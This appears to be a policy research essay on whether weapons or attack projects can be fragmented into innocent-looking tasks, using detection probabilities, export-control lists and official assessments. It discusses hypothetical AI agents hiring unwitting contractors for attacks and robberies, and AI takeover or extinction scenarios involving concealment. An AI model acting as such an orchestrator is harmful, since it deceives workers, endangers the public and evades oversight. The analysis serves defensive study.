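# Which Dangerous Physical Projects Can Be Split into Innocent-Looking Steps

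## The question, the terms and the routes compared

Anyone building a large physical project, such as a refinery or a weapon, depends on suppliers, hauliers, machine shops and laboratories, and most of those people know little beyond their own job. Fragmentation means dividing a project into tasks so that each person involved sees only a part. Companies do it to save money, and armed forces do it to keep secrets. Someone planning mass harm might do it because a stranger who would never knowingly help with an attack may well agree to carry a box. Officials who police the trade in weapons technology have worried for decades that states and terrorist groups might do this. More recently, people have raised the same worry in the debate about artificial intelligence, in reply to one particular objection.

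### The objection and the reply

The objection is that software cannot act in the physical world. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI argued that few if any robots have the dexterity to repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists the question of how AI systems can be dangerous without bodies among the objections he hears most. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a study of criminal law, Krook (2026) writes that academics have often assumed that AI systems cannot carry out physical tasks, or could do so only with advanced robots.

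The usual reply is that an AI system could get people to do the physical part. Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate machinery remotely and earn money. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking, and compares this to crime bosses running their businesses from prison. In Krook's more specific scenario, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) hires workers through ordinary freelance platforms and gives each of them part of a crime.

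AI agents can already hire people. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises a marketplace where agents can engage people for errands and claims more than 787,000 profiles, though nobody outside the company seems to have verified that figure. When the marketplace launched, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said it was probably a gimmick.

The reply conflates two claims, that people will help and that they will help without knowing what they are helping with. A blackmailed chemist knows that something is wrong, and so does an ally who has been promised a reward. Only the second claim depends on fragmentation, and it is much more convincing for some projects than for others.

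Krook gives the example of an agent that prepares an attack on a sporting event by handing out five errands, including renting storage space and buying tickets. All five are legal, and a worker who did one of them would learn nothing of the plan. But the list stops before anyone builds a weapon or carries out the attack, the stages at which a helper would be most likely to notice something. Krook does not need those stages, because he is asking whom a court could hold responsible. His paper is a legal argument and offers no evidence that an AI system has organised such an attack.

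Some projects consist mostly of ordinary work. Moving goods, renting premises and machining steel all have countless innocent explanations. Shaping weapons-grade uranium has very few, and a technician who received some with a drawing attached would not mistake the job for ordinary machining. Whether the reply is right therefore depends on the project, and judging how much it proves means checking each one for steps that are hard to explain innocently.

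### The terms, with a hired van

In another of Krook's examples, an AI agent working for a would-be bank robber hires one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere, a third to teach the robber to shoot and a fourth to teach him to pick locks.

The van is dual-use, meaning it has both a legitimate civilian use and a use in a weapon or attack. Hiring it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the plan. The orchestrator is the person, group or AI system that knows the whole plan and hands out its parts. Here that is the AI agent, since the robber knows the plan but doesn't hand out the work. An unwitting contractor does a task for pay without knowing what it is for, as the driver does if nobody has told him about the bank.

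Criminal law has an older term for people in the driver's position: an innocent agent is someone who is used by another person to commit a crime without knowing it. Krook illustrates the doctrine with the English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, suspecting nothing, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder and not the wife, although she had handed over the apple.

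A court asks what the worker knew, while someone trying to prevent an attack asks what the worker could have noticed and whether he would have told anyone. Krook mentions workers who suspect a crime and prefer not to ask, and he thinks the law may treat their deliberate ignorance as guilt. For prevention, these workers are a third group, since they have seen a warning sign and kept it to themselves. A project can therefore depend on people who are neither deceived nor full participants in the plan.

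### Three ways a project comes to light

A telltale step is one that reveals a harmful purpose to a competent observer who sees nothing else of the project. If the robber asks his lock-picking teacher how to open the vault of a named bank, the teacher can recognise the plan without knowing about the van or the shooting lessons. The observer must be competent because a courier might carry a piece of laboratory equipment across a continent without a second thought, while a specialist would immediately want to know who had ordered it. Governments try to close that gap with control lists, which name goods whose trade needs a licence or a declaration because they can be used for weapons. Listing an item brings an official into a sale that the seller might have thought routine.

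Several steps may also look suspicious together even if each looks innocent alone. Many people rent vans or take shooting lessons, but a detective who found both on one bank statement, along with lock-picking lessons, would probably want to question the customer. An aggregate signature is a sign that appears only when someone sees many steps together. For physical projects, the important examples are the total quantity of a material, the energy that a plant uses and the size of a site. Only an observer with a wide enough view can detect such signs, such as a customs service, an inspectorate or a platform that can connect a client's orders.

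The last possibility is that someone who knows the plan talks. They may confess, boast, quarrel with the others or have been an informer from the start. This can happen even if nothing about the goods looks odd.

Fragmentation does not work equally well against all three kinds of exposure. It can keep the number of people who know the plan small, which lowers the risk that one of them talks. It hides an aggregate signature from the individual contractor, but an observer with a wider view may still notice the material arriving and the plant drawing power. It does almost nothing to hide a telltale step, because whoever receives that step also receives the clue. An orchestrator could give such a step to a willing accomplice, but then one more person knows the plan and may talk. A project that seems safe from one kind of exposure may therefore be more open to another.

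Contractors hired by an AI orchestrator may not know that they are working for a machine. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, observe that workers on one marketplace where AI agents hire people "see only task descriptions, not upstream objectives". But that is also roughly true of a courier with a human employer. An AI system could make it cheaper and faster to hand out the fragments, but it would not make a conspicuous fragment less conspicuous.

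### The routes

Six kinds of project make a useful comparison, because their purposes become visible at different points.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or, at high levels, for weapons. Much of the engineering therefore has a civilian counterpart, but the final material has hardly any. The best-known attempt to spread the engineering across many workshops is the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, which traded in centrifuge parts.

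Chemical weapons harm people through toxicity, and their manufacture overlaps with that of ordinary industrial products. Weaponization is the stage between having a dangerous material and having a working weapon that an attacker can deliver.

Biological weapons use organisms that cause disease, or toxins that living things produce. Medical and agricultural laboratories use many of the skills needed to make them. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first infected, so the size of the laboratory may be a poor guide to the size of the harm. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo pursued both chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, with very different results.

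Large conventional weapons, such as giant guns, require heavy metalwork that civilian industry also uses. The standard example is Iraq's supergun, whose builders ordered barrel sections as petrochemical pipes.

Fighters in several conflicts have built drones from consumer parts that anyone may own. One small drone does limited damage, so whether drones can cause mass harm depends largely on how many are used.

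Finally, an attack on infrastructure may not involve a weapon in the usual sense. The harm comes from losing electricity, water or another service, and it depends on how many people lose it and for how long.

### Mass harm and extinction

Mass harm here means thousands of deaths or more, or the lasting loss of services that a large population needs to live. Human extinction means that nobody survives. Discussions of AI often conflate the two, although a route may cause mass harm without coming close to causing extinction.

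The physical scientist Michael Vermeer explains the difference in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article about work that he and two colleagues did at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by looking at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that even if AI fired all the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team did count pandemics as a plausible extinction threat, although the disease would somehow have to reach isolated communities. The outcomes short of extinction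 would still be unprecedented catastrophes.

Vermeer's team also identified four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going after society had collapsed. Fragmentation is mainly relevant to the third requirement. Mass harm is much easier to achieve than extinction because an attacker who wants to kill thousands does not need to meet the fourth.

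Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, disputes the RAND conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI system could first take control of society and then cause extinction in its own time and with simple means, as past genocides suggest. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that considers one weapon at a time, but it has less bearing on fragmentation, because an AI system that already governed people would have little need to deceive contractors. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* holds that extinction may seem unlikely, but that the uncertainty is deep and nobody can rule it out.

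Mass harm is a more useful standard than extinction for comparing the six routes, because we can judge them against it using past attacks, quantities and engineering limits. A giant gun or a long regional blackout might cause mass harm without threatening the species, and a route that can't cause mass harm can hardly cause extinction by its own effects.

### What kinds of evidence exist

No known study measures the whole question directly. Such a study would take complete projects, give their parts to people who did not know the purpose, and count how often somebody found out. Doing this with real weapons would be a crime. Researchers could use a harmless secret project instead, but it would be unclear how well the results applied to a project involving uranium, for example. Mehta and Deshkumar studied 303 task postings on the marketplace for AI agents. Their data are informative about hiring,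 but each posting is one fragment, and the data do not show what larger projects the fragments belonged to.

The available evidence is indirect and of several kinds. A probability argument can show how a small risk of exposure at each step adds up over a long project, if the figure for each step is defensible. Official technical assessments describe which parts of a weapons programme have civilian equivalents, but they usually deal with governments, which have budgets and territory that a private orchestrator would lack. Calculations of the material an attack requires, and measurements of what instruments can detect from outside, provide some information about aggregate signatures but none about whether a frightened employee will go to the police.

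Historical cases fill part of that gap, because they show whether real suppliers questioned the orders they received. But the cases are a skewed sample, since investigators write up the plots they discover, and a fragmented project that nobody recognised would leave no file. A plot's failure also doesn't prove that exposure stopped it, because many such projects fail for technical reasons. Records of drone use and of attacks on infrastructure contain far more events, but most are well below the level of mass harm.

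Trials with AI systems can test whether a model will plan a task, hire a worker or mislead one. They usually cover a short stretch of work under controlled conditions, and their results go out of date quickly as models improve. Expert scenario studies such as RAND's cover an entire route, but they rely on the judgement of the people who write them.

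## What simple probability says about splitting a project

Splitting a project among many strangers gives more people a chance to report it, but each of them sees less of the project and so has less reason to be suspicious. A short calculation can show when one of these effects outweighs the other. Its numbers are made up for illustration, except where a source is named.

### The basic calculation

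Suppose that a project has n steps, that a different person does each one, and that each person reports it with chance q. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that one person's decision makes no difference to anyone else's, and that a single report ends the project. The chance that the first person stays silent is 1 − q. The chance that the first two both stay silent is (1 − q) × (1 − q), and the chance that the whole project passes unnoticed is

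(1 − q)^n

A project with 10 steps and a 10 per cent chance of a report at each passes unnoticed about 35 per cent of the time. If the orchestrator divides every step into five, and the chance of a report at each of the 50 steps is only 2 per cent, the project passes unnoticed about 36 per cent of the time. The split requires 40 more people and improves the odds of going unnoticed by about 1.5 percentage points.

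The two results are close because, when q is small, the answer depends almost entirely on n times q. That product is the average number of reports if everyone did their step, and it equals one in both examples. Splitting therefore helps the orchestrator only if suspicion per step falls faster than the number of steps rises.

| Steps (invented) | Chance of a report at each (invented) | Chance that the project passes unnoticed |
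|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 8% |
| 50 | 2% | 36% |
| 50 | 1% | 61% |

Whether suspicion falls that fast depends on its cause. If a worker would be suspicious only on seeing two jobs together, separating them may remove the suspicion completely. But some causes don't shrink with the job. A client who won't give a name is just as odd when ordering one bracket as when ordering fifty, and dividing the order among more suppliers means more people meet that client.

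q also depends on several events. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to report it and reach an official who acts. If 40 per cent of workers notice, half of those report it and officials act on half of the reports, q is 10 per cent. Krook's workers who suspect a crime but prefer not to ask are among those who notice and don't report. Defenders could raise q by giving such people an easy way to report, even if nobody got better at spotting weapons.

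### Adding a telltale step

Some steps in a real project are more suspicious than others, so the formula needs a separate q for each one. Suppose the project with 50 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of being reported, also needs one telltale step with a 90 per cent chance. The project's chance of passing unnoticed then falls from 36 per cent to under 4 per cent.

Splitting the other work further can't make up for the risk at the telltale step. Even if the orchestrator made all 50 ordinary steps completely safe, the project would get past that step only one time in ten. The stages missing from Krook's list of five errands may therefore matter more than all the errands together.

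A project without a telltale step can still be vulnerable, because small risks add up. Michael Levi makes this argument in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, according to a review from the Arms Control Association. Terrorists who want a nuclear explosion must succeed at every stage, from acquiring the material to building, delivering and detonating the weapon. Levi concludes that several layers of defence, each fairly ineffective, may together work much better than they appear to. He calls this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism". His argument covers technical failure as well as discovery, whereas the formula above covers only discovery.

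A low chance that one project passes unnoticed is less reassuring if many groups try. If twenty separate groups each had a 3.6 per cent chance of passing unnoticed, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 52 per cent.

### Giving the telltale step to an accomplice

Giving the telltale step to an accomplice avoids the 90 per cent risk but adds someone who may talk. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to quantify that danger to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked Moon landing would soon be exposed. His model has the same basic form as the one above. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, he takes 1 − (1 − p)^N as the expected number of leaks per year. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later amended the equations for groups whose size changes, but the equation for a constant group still holds.

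Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that. The lowest result was about 4 leaks per million people per year and the highest about 245, a sixty-fold spread from three cases. At the lowest rate, roughly 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, compared with about 42 people at the highest.

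Both figures imply that a handful of accomplices is almost perfectly safe, which is a good reason not to apply them to a weapons plot. Grimes counted whole workforces, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer probably knew about the programme. He did this deliberately to lower p, which favours the conspirators. He also concedes that using only exposed secrets may raise p. More importantly, the people in his cases were employees of established institutions. Someone planning mass murder has to find accomplices first, and anyone who hears the proposal may go to the police. Recruitment is therefore a telltale step too, and Grimes's formula covers only what happens after it.

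In Grimes's model, only people with adequate knowledge of the deception count towards N, so an unwitting contractor doesn't count. Grimes thinks lasting secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. Fragmentation keeps N small but makes n larger, so it helps the orchestrator only if the uninformed strangers together pose less risk than fully informed insiders would.

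### The defender's difficulty

The calculation so far assumes that any report is enough to end the project. In practice, an official also receives reports about innocent customers and has to work out which reports matter.

Suppose that 50 of a million orders belong to the project, and that a check flags 2 per cent of the project's orders and 1 per cent of the rest. By the earlier formula, the check has a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the 50. But on average it produces one true alarm and about 10,000 false ones. An investigator who spent an hour on each would need about five working years to get through them, and nothing about the true alarm would make it stand out.

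A flag from the check doubles the odds that an order belongs to the project, but from a very low base. One in 20,000 of all orders belongs to the project, compared with about one in 10,000 of the flagged orders. Making the check more sensitive would help little if false alarms rose in proportion. Flagging 20 per cent of the project's orders and 10 per cent of the others would give ten true alarms and 100,000 false ones.

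A telltale step changes this calculation because innocent orders seldom look like it. Suppose a second check flags 90 per cent of telltale orders but only one innocent order in 10,000. It would produce about 100 false alarms per million orders, few enough for a small team to investigate. The step is useful to defenders both because people are likely to notice it and because few innocent customers order the same thing. Control lists rely on the second fact when they direct officials to goods with few buyers. They work less well for goods that every workshop buys, since an official who reviewed all of those orders would again face the 10,000 false alarms.

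### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of independence is the easiest to doubt. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later application of Grimes's model, explicitly assumes that leaks are independent events and that the process has no memory. But real contractors may share a trade, a town or an attitude to awkward questions. Suppose that in half of all cases the contractors are too trusting to report anything, and in the other half they are wary and each has a 4 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance is still 2 per cent, but a project with 50 steps now passes unnoticed about 56 per cent of the time instead of 36. The average understates the harm done by a trade in which nobody asks questions, because adding contractors who never report does not make detection any more likely.

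Dependence can also work against the orchestrator. One report may not prove much, but it may lead an official to warn other suppliers, who then check their orders more carefully. An official would take a second report about the same customer far more seriously than the first.

Failed work adds steps that aren't in the plan. If half of the 50 jobs have to be redone, there are 75 jobs that someone might report, and the chance of passing unnoticed drops to 22 per cent. Fragmentation probably makes such failures more common, because a machinist who doesn't know what a part is for will make it exactly as drawn, even if the drawing contains a mistake that a better-informed machinist could spot. Somebody also has to collect, test and assemble the pieces, which is hard to do without learning something about the whole.

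Contractors also ask questions, often routine ones about how hot a component will get or whether a cheaper material would do. Refusing to answer may seem strange, a false answer may produce the wrong part, and a true answer tells the contractor more than the orchestrator wanted him to know. The chance of a report can therefore rise with every conversation, which a single value of q fixed at the time of the order can't represent.

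The calculation also changes if someone can see several orders at once. If the million orders come from 20,000 customers with 50 orders each, a platform or inspector able to group them by customer has only 20,000 histories to compare. Suppose the project's combined orders would look wrong half of the time, and an innocent customer's once in a thousand. Checking every history would then produce about 20 false alarms. The combined orders are an aggregate signature in paperwork. Physical signs, such as a plant's energy use, may remain even if nobody connects the orders.

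The existence of a rule is also not enough to determine q. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has found in covert tests that single checks by licensing bodies can fail, and it later found the same for checks by sellers, so q is unknown and not constant.

### What the formula can't supply

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, multiplied the chances that a group would try to get a bomb or the material for one, succeed, end up with a working weapon and detonate it. He assumed two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. With his other values, about one attempt in eighteen led to an explosion, and the chance of at least one explosion in a decade was 29 per cent. When he halved both the chance of acquiring the material and the chance of turning it into a weapon, the ten-year chance fell to 8 per cent.

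Bunn calls his values one plausible set and invites readers who disagree to put in their own. He notes that 29 per cent was also the average answer in a 2005 poll of security experts, but says the match was chance, so it should not be taken as confirmation.

Downes and Hobbs (2017) report in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that published estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. There has been no large nuclear terrorist attack to base an estimate on, whereas insurers can count young drivers' accidents. They point out that Bunn's figures for black-market purchases are based on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained nuclear material. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk" because there is too little relevant data for anyone to give it a meaningful probability.

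They also object to multiplying chains of probabilities, a method engineers used to study machinery such as nuclear reactors. A valve's failure rate doesn't change because someone has installed an alarm, but terrorists adapt to defences. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination. To estimate the chance that a group will take a particular step, an analyst has to know the group's strategy, which is what the model was supposed to reveal. The same problem affects q, since an orchestrator who learns of a check may change the order, go elsewhere or give up.

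*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps step-by-step routes from AI systems to several kinds of catastrophe without giving any step a probability. This avoids false precision, but a flowchart without probabilities can't show that one 90 per cent step outweighs fifty steps at 2 per cent.

Downes and Hobbs would keep the models and use them to locate disagreements that further research might settle. Two people who argue about fragmentation could each fill in the formula and find that they agree about the van drivers and machine shops, and differ only on whether one specialist would recognise one order and whether he would call anyone. Evidence about what each weapon requires and how suppliers have responded to such orders might settle that, though more arithmetic won't.

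## Official assessments: how far each route uses ordinary goods and skills

The number of innocent uses the goods have largely determines whether a specialist would recognise an order as part of a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, compared nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on this point in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). A companion volume, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), covers the engineering.

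The office wanted to find steps that governments could control. It reasoned that difficult steps would make better control points than easy steps that use common equipment.

### The comparison of 1993

The table gives the office's findings in general terms.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium ore widely available; plutonium and partly enriched uranium mostly under international safeguards | No scarce raw material | Many basic chemicals in commercial use; some nerve-agent ingredients harder to buy |
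| Expertise | Many kinds of specialist, plus skill in fitting their work together | Industrial microbiologists, widely available | Chemists and chemical engineers, widely available |
| Equipment | Mostly specialised and hard to buy or build | Widely sold for civilian use | Mostly civilian, with one process unusual in industry |
| Plant | Costly and challenging | Small facilities may be enough | Manageable for a state |
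| Weaponization | Hard in every design, though many of the tools are dual-use | Keeping the agent potent is the main challenge | Advanced weapons somewhat difficult; tools close to those for ordinary munitions |
| Cost | About $200 million for the cheapest open programme, far more for a large secret one | Possibly under $10 million for a large arsenal | Tens of millions of dollars |

A nuclear weapons project is hardest near the beginning, when a country must obtain fissile material. The Office of Technology Assessment called this the greatest single obstacle for most countries because of its cost, the resources it requires and the risk of discovery. Work on the weapon itself is also difficult, but much of it uses machine tools found in ordinary factories.

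For biological weapons, most of the difficulty comes at the end. Production uses common equipment and skills, but living organisms and toxins are fragile and must stay potent through storage and delivery. The office thought an indiscriminate release would be much easier than a munition with a predictable military effect. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between, since most of the equipment is industrial but some ingredients and one process are unusual.

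For biological and chemical weapons, the office's row on expertise listed professions that many companies employ. For nuclear weapons, the office listed a wide variety of specialists and added that somebody must integrate their work skilfully. This matters for fragmentation because a contractor can hardly integrate the work without learning what the parts are for, so the task falls to the orchestrator or a knowing accomplice.

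The office also estimated that a larger clandestine nuclear programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much as the cheapest open one and might still fail or be discovered. Iraq spent many billions of dollars, partly to keep its work hidden and partly to pursue several enrichment methods at once.

These judgements are all about governments at the start of the 1990s. When the office described chemists as widely available, it meant that a state could recruit them. It did not consider whether they would do the work without knowing its purpose, or whether a stranger could hire them through a website. A private group would lack a state's budget and territory, but it might settle for much less than the large stocks of reliable weapons an army wants. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how specialised each step is, but only indirect evidence of whether an unwitting contractor would do it.

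### What a facility says about its owner's intentions

The three routes differ most clearly in what an outsider may conclude from finding a production site. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from the acknowledged nuclear-weapon states, may not run nuclear-material facilities outside international safeguards, the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that an unsafeguarded facility in such a country would probably indicate an illegal weapons programme. It noted one exception for non-weapon military uses, such as submarine propulsion.

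This conclusion depends on law as well as physics. Enrichment plants also make fuel for power stations, so an undeclared plant is suspicious mainly because an innocent owner would have declared it. Someone also has to find the plant, and Western intelligence agencies missed a large part of Iraq's enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

Finding a chemical plant does not support the same conclusion. Many legitimate plants could make a chemical agent, the toxic substance in a chemical weapon, so the office warned that "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability." There were hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities, and their layouts varied with their products. The ingredients of chemical agents were also used in medicines and pesticides. But the office thought that an aggregate signature, meaning several indicators from different sources taken together,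 could be highly suggestive.

Biological facilities are even harder to interpret. Almost all the production equipment was dual-use, and the office knew of no sign that clearly distinguished research on an offensive agent from research on a defensive vaccine. But it pointed out that the biotechnology industry was still young in 1993, so few sites had a legitimate reason to handle dangerous organisms or toxins, especially in developing countries. Inspectors would therefore have had relatively few innocent sites to rule out.

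That advantage has probably shrunk. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, describes a growing number of high- and medium-containment laboratories and finds that export controls now cover more biological transfers, particularly of software and technology. With more innocent orders to check, officials probably face more false alarms than they did in 1993.

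### Control lists as a second measure

Governments make their own judgements about dual use when they decide which goods need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, divides these goods into two lists. According to the group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?*, Part 1 covers items "especially designed or prepared for nuclear use", including nuclear material, reactors, and plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. Officials call this the Trigger List because selling an item on it triggers safeguards. Part 2 covers dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a weapon.

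A manufacturer who receives an order for a Part 1 item can tell that the customer is doing nuclear work, but not whether the customer wants a bomb, since a civilian fuel plant might need the same item. Safeguards let inspectors find out by seeing where the item goes.

Part 2 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, which covers dual-use goods, includes general industrial equipment, but also components for nuclear explosive devices and the equipment to test them. Some of these goods probably have thousands of innocent buyers and others only a few, so an order for one of the rarer items could alert a knowledgeable seller.

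The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, makes finer distinctions by sorting toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules according to both danger and civilian use. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, including some that armies have used as weapons.

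An order for a Schedule 1 chemical is therefore much more revealing than one for a Schedule 3 chemical, which a factory might buy by the tonne. The annex also makes clear that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. The treaty's test is what someone intends to do with a toxic chemical, which a list of substances cannot show.

For biology, the main lists come from the Australia Group (2026), in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation divides the lists into five categories. Two cover chemical ingredients and manufacturing equipment, two cover organisms and toxins that harm people, animals or plants, and the fifth covers dual-use biological equipment. No category corresponds to the nuclear list of specially designed equipment, which fits the Office of Technology Assessment's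 view that biological production uses little equipment unique to it.

When officials can learn little from the goods, they have to look at the customer. Smith and colleagues explain that licensing rules also cover prohibited end uses and restricted end users, and that exporters must take care to know whom they are supplying. These checks are most useful when they extend to the final user, because an intermediary may not know what the goods are for.

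Even deciding whether an item is on a control list takes skill. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available AI assistants frequently misclassify goods because they do not correctly apply the lists' nested conditions and exceptions. The mistakes go both ways, so a company relying on such an assistant might miss a controlled item or hold up a harmless one. So although a control list reflects what experts think about an item, the person who receives an order for it may not know their view.

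The lists are also political agreements. Governments leave out many useful goods because controlling them would disrupt ordinary trade. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that export controls cannot stop proliferation completely but do make it harder.

### Where the first telltale step falls

For nuclear weapons, the first step that reveals the project's purpose is making or obtaining fissile material. The Office of Technology Assessment found that every type of facility for producing weapon-grade material has unique features that inspectors could detect on site. Many also give off signs that instruments can detect from a distance. Someone who bought or stole the material would not need such a facility, and the office considered black-market sales one of the greatest dangers of the time. But a competent person who handled weapons-grade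 uranium in a private deal would recognize from the material alone that the project was dangerous.

The nuclear route is easier to interrupt because every design needs fissile material. An orchestrator might get ordinary workshops to make many of the other parts, but they are useless without it. In the earlier calculation, this means that every nuclear project has at least one step with a high chance of a report.

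For chemical weapons, the first clear telltale step usually comes later, with the finished agent. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding an agent in a plant's samples would be a clear indicator, since these substances have almost no civilian uses. A characteristic set of breakdown products could also reveal production. An order for one of the unusual ingredients might alert a supplier earlier, but orders for most of the equipment would not. A chemist who made the agent or recognised its formula would probably understand the purpose straight away, while a haulier who delivered a reactor vessel probably wouldn't.

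This rule has exceptions. Schedule 3 exists because some toxic chemicals with a history as weapons are also ordinary industrial products. In June 2026, the Australia Group expressed grave concern about the alleged use of one such chemical against Ukraine. With these chemicals, even the finished product may look innocent, in which case the first telltale step is making the weapon or using it.

Inspectors also need physical access to the agent. The Office of Technology Assessment said that no highly reliable technology could detect chemical-agent production from outside a site, and that investigators would need considerable access to collect the right samples. The Australia Group noted that the OPCW had reported a significant find of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment from the former government's programme in Syria in May 2026. People there had plainly witnessed a telltale step without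 telling the inspectors everything, and a government can keep such witnesses quiet far more easily than a private employer can.

Of the three, biological weapons give defenders the latest and least certain warning, because the clearest signs may not appear until weaponization and testing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought bulk storage, preparations for release and field trials would probably be easier to detect than production. Even these could have innocent explanations, such as research on microbes that kill crop pests. A small attack with a simple delivery method might also involve little testing.

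The office's answer was to combine many sources of information, especially agents, defectors and whistle-blowers. Defenders therefore depend on informed insiders most on the biological route, which is also where an orchestrator might gain most from hiding the purpose from the workforce.

Delivery systems can also reveal a weapons programme. Long-range ballistic missiles need extensive test flights that outsiders can readily see, so a missile programme is conspicuous even if individual missiles are not. But in 1993 it was already hard to tell without an inspection whether the owner of a civilian unmanned aircraft had converted it to military use.

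### Why not watch only the telltale step

In its discussion of chemical weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment argued against putting all the inspectors at the most revealing step. A cheat who knew that inspectors were watching a single point, even one they thought crucial, could concentrate on defeating them there. The office recommended an "interlocking web" of inspections, declarations and notifications, together with analysis that compared the results, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

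In an invented example, a single check lets 10 per cent of projects through, while three independent checks that each catch half together let through 12.5 per cent. If someone finds a way round one check, the single-check system catches nothing, but the system with three still catches 75 per cent.

The argument is strongest where a weapon can be made in several ways. The office observed that chemical agents can be made in many ways, though relatively few suit large-scale production, and that other countries would not necessarily copy the American process. Inspectors who looked only for that process might miss a different one. Fissile material is closer to a chokepoint because every nuclear weapon needs it, but a country can produce it in more than one way or try to buy it. Defenders therefore have good reason to concentrate on the telltale step, as long as they keep some checks elsewhere.

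These checks also hinder projects that they do not catch. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force secret programmes to gather technology from many sources. The pieces may not work together, and making them fit takes further research that exposes gaps in the group's knowledge. An orchestrator who splits up purchases to look harmless could face the same problem.

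### What has changed by 2026

Recent official work has changed the assessment of biology more than that of the other two routes. On chemistry, in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an OPCW expert group saw significant opportunities and manageable risks in AI, and recommended that it support human experts rather than replace them. These conclusions are general and give no reason to move the first telltale step away from the finished agent.

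The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) found the evidence inconclusive on whether AI models could substantially lower the barriers to biological weapons. On current data, it considered this unlikely for people with little or no specialist knowledge. In one large laboratory study, language models from mid-2025 helped novices no more than ordinary internet tools did, but TAB cautioned that newer models might do better and that experienced users might gain more. These findings appear in *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a summary of a TAB report that a parliamentary committee approved in July 2026.

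TAB divides threats between states and smaller groups much as the 1993 comparison does. It expects threats that need large-scale production or sophisticated delivery to come mainly from states. It thinks non-state groups may continue to use simpler methods, and that AI tools could make a significant difference there. This is worrying because the simpler methods also involve the least weaponization that could be detected.

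But companies that now make DNA to order could help reveal a project earlier. Some of them check both the genetic sequence and the customer, so an order for a dangerous sequence could alert a competent supplier long before anyone built or tested a weapon. TAB reports gaps in the current checks and suggests supporting a planned European law that would make harmonised checks mandatory across the European Union. Laboratories that run experiments for customers over the internet might also detect a project, since their staff may see work that a customer would once have done in private.

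Harvard University's Belfer Center describes the risk as a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing services, each useful by itself. If so, a company that sold only one of the three might see nothing wrong, because only the combination would be a warning sign. The center expects the most immediate danger to be that AI lowers barriers, partly by substituting for skills that used to take decades of experience.

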